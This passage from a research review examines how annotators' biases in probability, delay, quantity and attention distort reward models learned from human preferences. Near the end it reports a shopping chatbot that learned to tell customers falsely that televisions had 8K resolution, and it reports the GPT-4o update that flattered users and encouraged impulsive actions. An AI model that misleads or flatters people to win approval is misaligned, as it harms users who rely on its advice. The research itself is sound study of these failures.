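Like the theorems on hyperbolic discounting, these results describe the worst case, so a single misleading pair of reward functions is enough to break a guarantee. Skalse and Abate point out that restricting the candidate reward functions can remove such pairs. For instance, if the reward is known to depend on a single step, a wrong discount factor may do no harm. A learner that prefers simple rewards would also be unlikely to add 95 in one place and subtract 100 in another.

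This largely reconciles the theorems with the Lunar Lander results. Hong's learner inferred only one number, so it couldn't make offsetting changes. The learner in *Human irrationality* inferred three and did much worse. A neural network can represent a vast range of rewards, but training may make it less likely to learn the strange ones, and none of these studies measured how much less likely.

Skalse and Abate also object to how Hong and colleagues measure error. Doubling a reward function moves it a long way from the original, even though the ranking of policies stays the same. A tiny reward function and its negative are close together, even though they rank policies in opposite ways. Skalse and Abate also note that Hong's team assumes a single best-fitting reward function, which most real problems lack. These are good reasons not to generalise from the linear bound, but they matter less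 when the error is in the location of a landing pad, where distance has an obvious meaning.

### From demonstrations to comparisons

Comparisons let developers resolve some of this ambiguity. A demonstrator can only choose among the actions a situation offers, but developers can also ask an annotator about an accident that is certain or has a 50% chance, and the answers would expose an extra penalty of 1,900. If every comparison involves the same 1% risk, the ambiguity remains.

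A response-level reward model escapes the theorems about discounting and transition probabilities, because fitting it involves neither. It has a different weakness, which Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, describes with a simple formula for the log-odds that a person picks one answer over another:

log-odds = η + β × (true difference in reward)

Here η is a bias, and β measures how much attention the person gives to the true difference, which can vary between comparisons. If β is constant and each answer has its own fixed bias, the fitted reward is exactly β times the true reward plus that bias. The Bradley-Terry model then fits the data perfectly, so checking the fit won't reveal the error. An annotator who always marks down plans with a stated 1% risk by the same amount would produce this kind of error. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) likewise argues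 that reward models can often tolerate random labelling errors but will probably learn errors that consistently go in one direction.

Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when the majority is right about every pair. Suppose A is the best of three plans and C the worst, and annotators compare each pair 100 times. A beats B 52 times and C 55 times, because A's advantages are hard to notice. C's faults are obvious next to B, so B beats C 80 times. When each pair is compared equally often, the Bradley-Terry model ranks options by total wins. B has 128 wins and A has 107, so the model ranks B first. Similarly, a plan whose main advantage is a distant benefit or a slightly lower risk could rank below one whose merits are easier to notice.

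Uneven attention should also lead to preferences that no single set of scores can reproduce. Xing examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models, and found more such preferences than chance would explain. Uneven attention could be the cause, but so could differences in taste between voters.

Comparisons also become fragile when people nearly all agree. An increase from 50% to 51% changes the log-odds by 0.04, but an increase from 99% to 99.99% changes them by 4.6. Xu and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment*, show what this does to pairs that nobody has compared. Suppose C beats B only 2% of the time, and two reward models estimate that A beats C 98.01% and 99.99% of the time. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the first predicts that A beats B in 50% of choices and the second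 in 99.5%. (The paper gives the second figure as 96%, which appears to be a slip.)

Researchers tested how sensitive learned preferences are to the training data, using the language model Llama-3-8B and direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The training data was a set of invented comparisons among three animals, with one pair left out. Small changes in this data could swing the model's preference on the missing pair from near 0% to near 100%, though not always where the theory predicted. People's choices are likely to be nearly unanimous when the worst harms are involved, so the values a model learns for those harms may be especially unstable.

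In 2026, Horter and colleagues tested the effect of biased annotators more directly, by simulating annotators who picked a biased answer over a correct one three times out of four. With β = 1, a Bradley-Terry model trained on these choices should score the biased answer about 1.1 points higher, and they report that standard training drifts towards the biased preferences. One of their two datasets covers eight biases, including the gambler's fallacy and the sunk cost fallacy, but not probability weighting, hyperbolic discounting or scope insensitivity.

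A wrong model of the judge can do damage even when the judge is unbiased. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) takes a language model that accurately predicts the results of a simulated push and trains it with a Bradley-Terry objective on a truthful judge's choices between its predictions. This training moved 27 to 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that could not happen. A fitting method based on the judge's actual rule avoided the shift using the same comparisons.

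The damage depended on whether the model wrongly assigned probability to hazards. When it did, the predicted risk exceeded a preset threshold, so the system rejected safe actions. When no hazards were involved, the loss in utility averaged less than one percentage point.

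## Can choice data reveal which distortion is at work?

A learner with a roughly correct model of how people distort probabilities, delays or quantities can do better than one that assumes no distortion. Learning the distortion from choices is hard because the same choice often fits either a distortion or an unusual preference.

Suppose someone is indifferent between a sure 30 and a 50% chance of 100. They may value money in proportion to the amount but give the 50% chance a weight of only 0.30, so the gamble is worth 30 to them. Or they may weight the probability correctly and value an amount x at x^0.576, so the sure 30 and the gamble (half of 100^0.576) are both worth about 7.1. A mixture of the two can also explain the choice. For example, the 1992 curve gives a 50% chance of a gain a weight of 0.42, which fits if value grows as x^0.72.

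These explanations imply different rewards. If the person distorts the probability, 100 is worth 3.3 times as much as 30. If they have a curved value function instead, 100 is worth only twice as much. A planner that uses true probabilities will choose a 40% chance of 100 over a sure 30 if it learned the first ratio, but will choose the sure 30 if it learned the second.

More choices of the same kind can't distinguish the two explanations, because both predict that the person will trade a 50% chance of any prize for 30% of that prize for certain, whether the prize is 10 or 10,000. Varying the probability can rule out some combinations of weights and values. If the person also overvalues a 1% chance, for example, they can't be weighing probabilities correctly and valuing money at x^0.576. But many combinations still fit, because a gamble with a single prize is worth w(p)·v(x), and raising every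 weight and every value to the same positive power never changes which of two such gambles is worth more.

### Questions in which the weights cancel

The trade-off method, which Wakker and Deneffe introduced in *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* (1996), measures value without knowing the weights. In each question, a person compares two gambles on the same coin toss and names the amount that would make them equally good:

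- x₁ or 0, against 30 either way
- x₂ or 0, against x₁ or 30
- x₃ or 0, against x₂ or 30

Let w be the weight of the better outcome and 1 − w the weight of the worse one. The answer to the second question then means that

w·v(x₂) + (1 − w)·v(0) = w·v(x₁) + (1 − w)·v(30)

and therefore

v(x₂) − v(x₁) = ((1 − w)/w) · (v(30) − v(0))

The right-hand side is the same in every question, so each step up the sequence adds the same value, whatever w is. Measured in money, the steps are equal if value is linear and grow if extra money matters less and less.

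| Explanation of the original choice | Amounts, starting from 30 | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of 0.30, linear value | 100, 170, 240 | 70, 70, 70 |
| Weight of 0.42, value x^0.72 | 100, 189, 291 | 70, 89, 102 |
| Weight of 0.50, value x^0.576 | 100, 202, 333 | 70, 102, 131 |

All three explanations predict the same answer to the first question, but their predictions differ from the second question onwards. Once the value curve is known, the original choice also gives the weight, v(30)/v(100).

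The method is valid under cumulative prospect theory as long as all outcomes are gains, or all are losses, and their ranking stays the same. It doesn't need a stated probability. Wakker and Deneffe point out that the gambles can depend on whether surgery succeeds, or on an outcome that will "probably" happen, provided the person gives the word the same weight each time. This could be useful when annotators read that a side effect is "rare".

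In one experiment, students and medical residents imagined having one of two diseases and chose between operations that would give them different numbers of years to live. Starting from 6 years, the 41 people with usable answers named 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years on average. The steps between these numbers grew from 5.3 to 8.4 years, so extra years mattered somewhat less as life got longer.

Twenty people also answered a more traditional question about a gamble between living for the longest period in their sequence and living for 6 years. They stated the chance of the longest period that would make the gamble as good as getting the first step for sure. The first of four equal steps is a quarter of the way up the value scale, so under expected utility the answer should be 25%. The average answer was 53.5%, so a learner that assumed expected utility would give 11.3 years a value more than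 halfway up the scale.

The average answer to that question was 35.8% when it was about investment returns instead of years. People's value for years of life looks much more curved than their value for money under the traditional method, but the two curves are similar under the trade-off method. Wakker and Deneffe conclude that people treated the two kinds of risk differently. Probability weighting may not explain all of the gap, because people also tend to pay extra attention to probabilities when they have to name one.

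Each question in this method uses the previous answer, so errors accumulate, and the error in the ninth amount can be three times that in the first. Some people may also add the same amount each time, which looks like linear value. Sixteen of 81 participants gave answers of this kind.

Later related methods also avoid assuming a particular formula. In *Source-dependence of utility and loss aversion*, Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues extended the trade-off method to measure loss aversion. Van de Kuilen and Wakker (2009) introduced a way to measure the probability weighting function.

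### Curved value can look like impatience

Suppose a person is indifferent between 100 now and 120 in a year. If they value money linearly, their discount rate is 20%. But if they value money at x^0.576, 120 is worth only 11% more than 100, so their discount rate is 11%. People who care less about extra money need more of it to make up for a delay, even if they are only slightly impatient.

*Eliciting Risk and Time Preferences* (Andersen, Harrison and colleagues, 2008) measured attitudes to both risk and delay among Danish adults. The participants were generally risk averse, and accounting for this gave significantly lower discount rates than previous studies had found. The main results were similar with exponential and hyperbolic discounting. A learner that ignores curved value will likewise tend to overestimate discounting, and because it divides by the discount factor, it will then overvalue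 delayed benefits.

This correction can be too large if the choices between gambles reflect probability weighting as well as curved value. In the opening example, a person with a probability weight of 0.42 and a value function of x^0.72 has a discount rate of 14%. An analyst who attributed all of the person's caution to curved value would estimate a rate of 11%.

Andersen, Harrison and colleagues (2014) argue in *Discounting Behavior* that identifying the shape of discounting takes several kinds of task and several time horizons. In separate experiments, they found that people dislike gambles whose outcomes are positively correlated across periods. This conflicts with the usual assumption that a stream of rewards is worth the sum of its discounted parts.

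### Behaviour alone fits any reward

The methods above work because they assume a specific formula for how people choose, such as values multiplied by weights. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what a learner could infer without such an assumption. They describe a person as a reward function plus a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. They also suppose that the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help.

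Even then, every reward function fits the behaviour perfectly when combined with some planner. Armstrong and Mindermann prove this with a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the person's actual behaviour. As a result, whatever policy an AI system follows, its loss is at least half the largest possible loss under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both planner and reward, and find that three absurd explanations are among the simplest:

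- The person wants nothing and would behave this way whatever the reward.
- The person wants to do exactly what they do, and always succeeds.
- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do, and always fails.

Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, and these three explanations need only a few more lines of code. A sensible explanation has to add much more, including how strongly each bias acts in each situation. For instance, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, with an informal argument, that these details make the sensible explanation longer.

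Preferring simpler explanations also can't distinguish an explanation from one in which the reward has the opposite sign and the planner seeks the worst outcome instead of the best. Someone who takes the sure 30 may want money and dislike risk, or they may want to lose money and consistently choose against that goal.

A response-level reward model, which copies annotators' distortions, comes close to assuming that people want exactly what they do.

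The argument about simplicity can be challenged. A program's length depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that a suitably contrived language would make the sensible explanation the shortest. One could also object that the same reasoning would prevent physicists from separating the laws of nature from the initial state of the universe, which they seem able to do.

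Armstrong and Mindermann don't consider the problem hopeless. People routinely judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree. They must therefore share some assumptions that they didn't get from observing behaviour, and designers could give learners similar ones.

Shah and colleagues tried two such approaches in 2019, both assuming that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. One also assumed that the person plans reasonably well, which rules out the mirror image. The other gave the learner some tasks with known rewards, so that it could learn how the person plans before inferring rewards in other tasks. In simulations, learning how the person planned could work better than assuming the wrong bias. But the neural network that imitated the planning was inaccurate, and the resulting errors outweighed the benefit of learning how the person planned, even when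 some rewards were known.

Tung and colleagues' learner, which used prospect theory, also relied on an assumption about the planner. Such assumptions aren't always enough. Skalse and Abate proved that even a learner that knows a hyperbolic discounter's exact discount curve can't always identify the reward.

### When annotators miss a difference

Inattention makes comparisons ambiguous in a similar way. Xing's formula (with η for bias and β for attention) draws on the theory of rational inattention, in which people gather information only as long as it is worth the effort. An annotator can see at once that an answer is incoherent, but finding a subtle factual error takes more effort. A 50-50 split can therefore mean that two answers are equally good, or that one is much better in a way annotators didn't notice.

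If each answer has a single score, the log-odds of people's choices must add up. Suppose people choose A over B with log-odds of 0.4, or 60% of the time, and B over C with log-odds of 2.0, or 88% of the time. They should choose A over C with log-odds of 2.4, or 92% of the time. Xing proves that scores can reproduce a set of choices exactly if and only if the log-odds add up in this way around every loop of comparisons.

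In Xing's example, the true rewards of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, but people choose A over C only 60% of the time because A's advantage over C is hard to see. No set of Bradley-Terry rewards fits the choice rates for all three pairs. With equal numbers of each comparison, the model ranks B first, even though most people choose the better option in every pair. Without the comparisons of A with C, the model would give A 2.4, B 2.0 and C 0, which is the right order. The learned ranking therefore depends on which pairs developers choose to show.

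A more flexible model can't solve the problem with the same data. Xing proves that any set of rewards fits any choice probabilities if η can take a different value for each pair. Even with η fixed at zero, any rewards that rank each pair as the majority did will fit, given suitable values of β. In the example, A could be worth 10 instead of 2 if people paid even less attention to its advantages.

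Making up for inattention also takes many more choices. If the true difference between two options is 1 and β is 0.1, people choose the better option 52.5% of the time. By Xing's bound, it then takes at least 324 choices to identify the better option with a 5% chance of error, and halving β quadruples this minimum.

Xing searched 57,477 comparisons of language models from Chatbot Arena for loops of preferences that no set of scores could reproduce. Removing ties and pairs with fewer than 100 votes left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. The inconsistent part of the log-odds made up 4.2% of their total sum of squares. Random voting error alone would produce 2.5% on average, and it reached 4.2% in fewer than 1% of simulations. The evidence is weaker when ties count as half a win for each side, because random voting error would then produce an inconsistency at least as large as the observed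 one 6% of the time.

The misfit was real but small. Using the best single scores loses 0.0034 bits of information per vote, compared with the one bit in a fair coin toss. Inattention or differences in taste could be the cause, but so could the mix of prompts, since one model may beat another at coding and lose to it at poetry.

To observe attention more directly, Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The right answers were known, and a given difference affected some participants' choices six times as strongly as others'. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was closer but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. The response time carried 0.035 bits about how much closer it was. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when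 the difference was largest.

Looking at one bar for a second longer than the other was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log-odds of choosing it, but people may look longer at an option because they are about to choose it. Judging angles is also much simpler than comparing answers from a language model.

Xing's results concern attention, and neither dataset measures probability weighting, discounting or insensitivity to quantity. The loop test would often miss these distortions because the log-odds still add up when each answer's bias is the same in every comparison. Data could therefore pass the test perfectly even if people consistently overweighted a risk, discounted a delayed benefit and saw a large rescue as only slightly better than a small one.

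Preferences around a loop of comparisons can fail to add up if the strength of a distortion depends on which alternative an answer is compared with. For example, annotators may respond to the number of people saved when both answers state it, but largely ignore it when only one does. Response times would help show whether a near-even split reflects a close call, but they couldn't show that a quick, confident choice rested on a distorted probability.

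### What a preference dataset would need

To tell the distortions apart, developers would have to state probabilities, delays and quantities as numbers and vary them independently. In ordinary answers, the three tend to vary together, because the worst harms are usually unlikely and the largest benefits often take years. The table lists comparisons that would separate the distortions.

| To estimate | Include comparisons of |
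|---|---|
| The value of outcomes | Sure, immediate outcomes, and risky plans that follow the trade-off pattern |
| Probability weighting | The same outcome at several probabilities, from 1% or less up to certainty |
| Discounting | The same guaranteed outcome at several delays, including pairs in which one option is immediate and pairs in which both are delayed |
| Response to quantity | Different amounts of the same good, each traded against a common yardstick such as hours of work |

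Gains and losses need separate comparisons, since people weigh and discount them differently. Developers should also tell annotators that delayed benefits are guaranteed, because annotators may otherwise discount them for being uncertain.

The dataset should include several answers from each annotator, linked by an anonymous ID, so that differences between people aren't mistaken for inconsistency within one person. Response times and a few questions with obvious answers would help measure attention.

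Even a perfectly measured value curve can't distinguish scope insensitivity from a real preference about quantity, so developers need other evidence too. They could show annotators what their answers imply and ask whether, on reflection, they agree. Those judgments would serve the same purpose as the known rewards in Shah's experiments.

Reward-model datasets consist of choices, so annotators would choose between fixed gambles instead of naming amounts. One useful question would ask them to choose between a coin toss that pays 186 or nothing and one that pays 100 or 30. Someone with linear value who gives a 50% chance a weight of 0.30 prefers the first toss, while someone who weighs probabilities correctly and values money at x^0.576 prefers the second. Choices are noisy, so suppose 56% of answers would favor the first toss under the first explanation and 46% under the second. About 250 answers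 would then distinguish the two explanations, with a 5% chance of error either way. Measuring the whole probability-weighting and value curves would take many such questions and probably several thousand answers, which is still small compared with the roughly 33,000 prompts used to train InstructGPT's reward model.

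## Do preference datasets show these distortions?

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, lists risk aversion and myopia among the biases that could influence raters. Its discussion of these biases cites psychology experiments but reports no measurements of people who rate AI outputs.

### What direct evidence would look like

A direct test would have real annotators compare answers that differ only in a stated probability, delay or quantity. A reward model trained on their choices would then score the same answers, and its scores would show whether it had learned any distortion in those choices.

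The scale of a reward is arbitrary, so the test should use the ratio of two score differences, which doesn't depend on the scale. The table assumes that a response-level reward model has copied its annotators exactly, and that they follow the 1992 curve for losses, discount hyperbolically with k = 0.05 per day, and value saving n people at n^0.2. It gives ratios that would reveal each distortion under these assumptions.

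| What the answers vary | Ratio to calculate | Without the distortion | With the distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a harm | Fall in score from 1% to 2%, divided by the fall from 50% to 51% | 1 | 3.6 |
| Delay of a benefit | Fall from day 30 to day 60, divided by the fall from day 0 to day 30; then the same ratio 30 days later | The same both times | 0.25, then 0.45 |
| Number of people saved | Rise from 1,000 to 10,000, divided by the rise from 100 to 1,000 | 10 | 1.6 |

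Scoring a few hundred such answers would take very little compute. *Utility Engineering* (2025) asked the language model GPT-4o similar questions, offering it $1,000 now or various sums one to 60 months later. A reward model could score the same options.

As of December 2026, however, no one appears to have published an audit of this kind for a public reward model or for any of the well-known public datasets: HH-RLHF (Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless dialogue), PRISM, Chatbot Arena or HelpSteer (Nvidia's collection of rated answers).

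The datasets' purposes help explain the gap. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), for example, pairs what people say they value with their ratings of particular answers, and focuses on topics where people from different cultures disagree. This helps researchers study differences in values, but the dataset doesn't include ratings of the same plan with a 1% risk and with a 2% risk.

### What audits of datasets have measured

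Existing audits mostly cover style and safety. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained reward models on HH-RLHF and added four measured features to the text: an answer's length, its toxicity, whether it refuses the request and how closely it matches the prompt. These features improved predictions of which answer people chose. A stated probability could be a fifth feature, but only if enough answers contain one.

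*Feedback Forensics* (2025) compares what annotators reward in PRISM, MultiPref and votes from a chatbot arena. Unlike the PRISM and MultiPref annotators, the arena voters showed no clear preference for polite models and did little to encourage less harmful answers. If annotators value politeness differently across datasets, a probability curve measured in one dataset might not hold in the others.

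The loops of inconsistent preferences in Chatbot Arena votes don't settle the matter either, since they have several possible causes.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, asked whether annotators' answers are stable enough to count as preferences. They examined PRISM and PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of prompts, and mean ratings moved by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

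Random errors that cancel out shouldn't move the average by 13 points. For judgments of harm, the result therefore casts doubt on Lambert's rule of thumb that human preference data are noisy but have little bias. However, removing any group of annotators would reverse some close verdicts, and people who answer inconsistently may also hold different views about harm.

Consistency checks, like the search for loops, miss any distortion that an annotator applies every time. Ghafouri and colleagues make the same point about an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative". But they also propose giving annotators the same item in different words, such as a 90% survival rate and a 10% mortality rate, which would show whether wording moves the reference point between losses and gains.

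### What audits of reward models have measured

The closest thing to an audit of how reward models treat probability is a test of how they treat hedged answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five public reward models, including the leader of a standard benchmark. They used questions with known answers and added a phrase like "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the start of some answers. When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%. All five also preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer with a hedge.

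This concerns the writer's confidence in a fact, not the chance that a plan goes wrong, so it isn't evidence about a weighting curve. It does show how an audit of risk could reach a wrong conclusion. A reward model might score "this drug has a 1% chance of causing a bleed" lower because the sentence sounds hesitant, and an auditor who compared it with an answer that mentions no risk would mistake this for overweighting. Comparing 1% with 2% in otherwise identical sentences avoids the problem.

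A reward model may also appear insensitive to scope because it processes text poorly. *Reward Auditor* (2025) altered prompts and answers and checked whether public reward models still made the right choices. Changes to the style of the answer disrupted those choices more than changes to the prompt, and the paper suggests that some of the models rely more on surface wording than on meaning. Such a model might barely change its score when 2,000 birds become 200,000, even if every annotator had taken the numbers seriously.

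Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, found a pattern closer to the psychology of losses and gains. They had ten public reward models score every word and word fragment in their vocabularies (up to about 256,000) as an answer to a question about the greatest, best or worst thing ever. When the question was about the best thing, the scores separated good words from one another more sharply than bad words. When it was about the worst thing, the scores on average separated bad words more sharply, but only five of the ten models showed this clearly.

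People similarly focus on the attractions when asked which of two holidays they would prefer, and on the drawbacks when asked which they would cancel. Christian and colleagues point out that annotators are normally asked to choose the better response rather than the worse one, which may leave reward models poor at telling bad outcomes apart.

The same team also came closest to testing people and reward models on the same items. The website EloEverything had collected 1.8 million comparisons from 12,515 users, who chose between things such as sliced bread and bike lanes. The researchers had the ten reward models rank these items and measured their agreement with the users on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is none. Agreement was 0.19 among the users' 100 favourites and 0.08 among the 100 they ranked lowest. Users ranked the Holocaust last, but most of the models ranked it substantially higher.

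Scope insensitivity would produce weak discrimination among terrible things, but the items include no quantities, and the website's users were not the annotators whose choices trained these models. Christian and colleagues also found that part of the difference between the models' rankings depended on which pretrained language model each one started from. A human-like bias in a reward model may therefore come from the pretraining text rather than the annotators, and only the annotators' own choices on the same items could show which.

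### Choices that state a risk and a benefit

The most promising human data come from outside language-model training. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including the chance that the body would reject the kidney, the years of life a successful transplant would add, the number of dependent children and the years spent waiting. In most pairs, a computer drew every fact randomly and independently, so researchers can separate the effect of a risk on people's choices from the effect of a benefit.

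The study used roughly 100,000 choices from 404 people, who each completed three to five sessions of 60 comparisons. That is far more than the few thousand needed to measure a weighting curve, provided the stated probabilities cover the range of interest.

Keswani and colleagues were studying whether people's moral preferences change over time, so they fitted a simple Bradley-Terry model:

log-odds of choosing A over B = Σ (weight of a fact) × (its value for A − its value for B)

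This formula can't show probability weighting, because it treats a rise in the chance of rejection from 1% to 2% the same as a rise from 50% to 51%. It also can't represent expected utility properly, because it adds the chance of rejection and the years gained when it should multiply them. An extra 10 percentage points of risk reduces the expected gain by two years for a patient who would gain 20 years, but by only about ten weeks for a patient who would gain two years.

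A reanalysis could test whether replacing the straight line with a curve improves predictions. It could test people's response to life years in the same way, but a flat response could reflect either diminishing value or discounting, because the twentieth year gained is both an extra year and a distant one. The years on the waiting list can't be used to measure discounting because they lie in the past.

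The reanalysis would have to deal with unstable answers. Participants saw six of the pairs repeatedly and changed their answers 6 to 20% of the time on average, more often when the trade-offs were difficult. Some also considered fewer facts in later sessions. If a participant stops looking at the chance of rejection, their choices won't depend on it, whatever their weighting curve. Annotators with long queues of answers have the same reason to simplify, and a reward model fitted to their choices would learn that the neglected fact doesn't matter.

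### Do annotators look ahead?

The simplest form of myopia is judging a clip only by what happens in it. Knox and colleagues collected relevant data from people recruited online, who learned to steer a delivery van around a grid. The instructions gave the rewards in dollars: +50 for reaching the destination, −50 for hitting a sheep, and −1 or −2 for each move, depending on the road surface. Participants then compared pairs of short routes. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the team had 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

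They tried to predict these choices with two formulas. One adds up the rewards along the route. The other uses regret, meaning how far the route falls short of the best possible driving, so it also depends on what the van can still achieve from its final position. Suppose two routes each have a total reward of -2, but one ends nearer the destination. The summed-reward formula predicts a 50-50 split, while the regret formula predicts that most people will choose the route that ends nearer.

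| Formula | Loss | Typical probability given to people's actual choices |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.69 | 50% |
| Summed reward | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The regret formula predicted people's preferences better than summed reward did, though neither was close to perfect. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to prefer the route that improved the van's position, so annotators evidently consider what happens after a clip ends.

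That is evidence against complete neglect of the future, but not against discounting. The team compared the regret formula, which assumed no discounting, with a formula that ignores everything after the clip, so someone who gives later rewards somewhat less weight could fit the data too. The future here was also just a few more moves in a game whose goal the instructions had explained. The van's movements weren't random, so the choices can't reveal probability weighting.

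The choice of formula did affect the learned rewards. Both formulas led to near-optimal driving with about 180 or more preferences, but the regret formula did so more often with between 18 and 91. The summed-reward formula also needed a second batch of comparisons, which the team had collected only to improve its results. Without that batch, it led to worse driving than random moves. This is rare evidence from real rather than simulated choices that a wrong assumption about how people choose can make the learned rewards worse.

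Data for language models are less informative about delay. Developers usually treat a whole answer as a single step, and Knox and colleagues point out that with one step, the discount factor doesn't affect the choices that the summed-reward formula predicts. Under that formula, researchers can't use such comparisons to estimate how much annotators discount, however many they collect. To make that possible, the text of the answers would have to describe delays.

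### Risks that annotators imagine

Annotators who look ahead have to guess how well the AI system will perform. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) tested whether that guess affects annotators' choices. Participants compared 15 pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car. In both videos of a pair, the car drove legally along the same road, but in one it drove more cautiously and in the other it drove faster, in a way that would be dangerous if it made a mistake.

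Before starting, one group saw a video of the car driving well, another saw it drift across lanes and crash, and a control group saw neither. After quality checks, each group had 46 people. The crash group chose cautious driving more often than the group that saw good driving (p = 0.015). The effect was small to moderate. Ignoring ties, a randomly chosen person from the crash group would have a more cautious average than one from the good-driving group about 65% of the time.

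Neither group differed significantly from the control group, and the analysis included only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence, so the finding needs repeating. It is still a reason for caution about inferring probability weighting from preference data. An annotator who rejects the fast car may be overweighting a small risk or may believe that the risk is larger, and we can't tell which from the dataset unless the comparison states the odds.

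Such beliefs need not be mistakes, since a cautious route is better for a car that can't drive perfectly. But overestimating the risk of error can reduce the benefit of training. In a simulation by Dandekar and colleagues, annotators trained agents to cross a grid with cliffs, assuming that the agents would move at random at a certain rate. When an agent made no random moves and the annotator knew it, the average return was 7.9. The return fell to 3.5 when the annotator wrongly assumed that the agent moved at random 10% of the time.

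### Feedback before and after the consequences

If annotators neglect delayed consequences, their ratings should change once they see those consequences. In *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation), Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared feedback given before and after the outcome was known, using chatbots that advise shoppers. After each conversation, a simulated customer decides what to buy. In ordinary training the judge compares conversations at that point, whereas in hindsight training it first sees how the purchase turned out.

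A language model, Llama-3.1-70B, supplied the training data as the judge, not a person. With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while the real benefit to customers fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to mislead, for instance by telling a customer who needed an 8K television that two models on sale had 8K resolution when none did. With hindsight feedback, both satisfaction and benefit rose.

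The team then ran a study with 200 people, assigning half to each chatbot. Participants had a requirement to meet, asked the chatbot about products whose features they couldn't see, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then found out whether the product met the requirement, and everyone gave a second rating. Buyers could also return the product, and the team counted returns as regret. The benefit score is −1 for a purchase that fails the requirement, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for the cheapest suitable product.

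| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |
| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |

Customers gave both ratings in a single session, and the fall from 3.74 to 2.65 reflects a change in what they knew. Even a customer who cared nothing about next year would have given a low first rating if they had already known that the television lacked 8K. The study therefore shows that people reward advice they can't check, but it provides no evidence about how they discount delayed outcomes.

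A study could separate discounting from missing information by telling some annotators the outcome in advance, and saying that it arrives today for half of them and in a year for the rest. If these informed annotators rate a bad purchase higher when the harm is a year away, they are discounting the harm. If only the uninformed annotators rate the purchase well, the cause is missing information. The distinction affects training because showing annotators the outcome supplies the missing information but doesn't stop them from discounting a delayed harm.

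The best-known deployed case of the same problem is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on April 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company attributed the behavior to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

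OpenAI gave a fuller account on May 2 in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It said the update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable answers. Tests with a small number of users had gone well, and the company released the update even though some expert testers had found that the model felt slightly off. In 2026, Fein and colleagues still found sycophancy in public reward models.

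The episode shows that an immediate reaction can be a poor guide to what people would want on reflection, but not that discounting was the reason. As in the shopping study, users clicked before they knew whether the advice was any good. Some may simply like agreement, which would be a preference about the conversation itself and not a failure to care about the future. The update also changed several things, including how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the main reward signal that had limited sycophancy. Nobody has published the same users' ratings of the same answers a month later, and even those would reflect both what the users had learned and how much they discount.

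## Do models trained on human feedback show human-like risk and time preferences?

Researchers have tested finished language models on choices such as $1,000 now or $2,000 next year far more than they have tested annotators or reward models, because anyone can ask a chatbot which it would prefer. If annotators' distortions of probability, delay and quantity pass through a reward model into the language model trained on it, that language model should show the same distortions.

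These tests give only indirect evidence about human feedback, because a model's answer has several possible sources. The model was pretrained on text by people who buy lottery tickets and put off dull tasks, and some of that text describes the experiments economists used to measure these habits. It then went through instruction tuning, where it learned to imitate good answers, and preference training with a reward model. The wording of the question can also affect the answer. The most useful studies therefore test the same model before and after a single stage of training.

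### Risk

*How Ethical Should AI Be?* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2024), an early before-and-after study, found a large change in risk preferences after fine-tuning. The researchers started with a version of Mistral, a small open model, and about 180 questions, each with a good and a bad answer. Roughly a third of the questions tested harmlessness, a third helpfulness and a third honesty. The researchers fine-tuned one model on each third and another on all the questions. They asked each model 180 times what its attitude to risk was as an investor, and 100 times how much of $10 it would stake on a coin toss that would either double the stake or lose it.

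| Tuned on | Risk-loving answers | Risk-neutral | Risk-averse | Average stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
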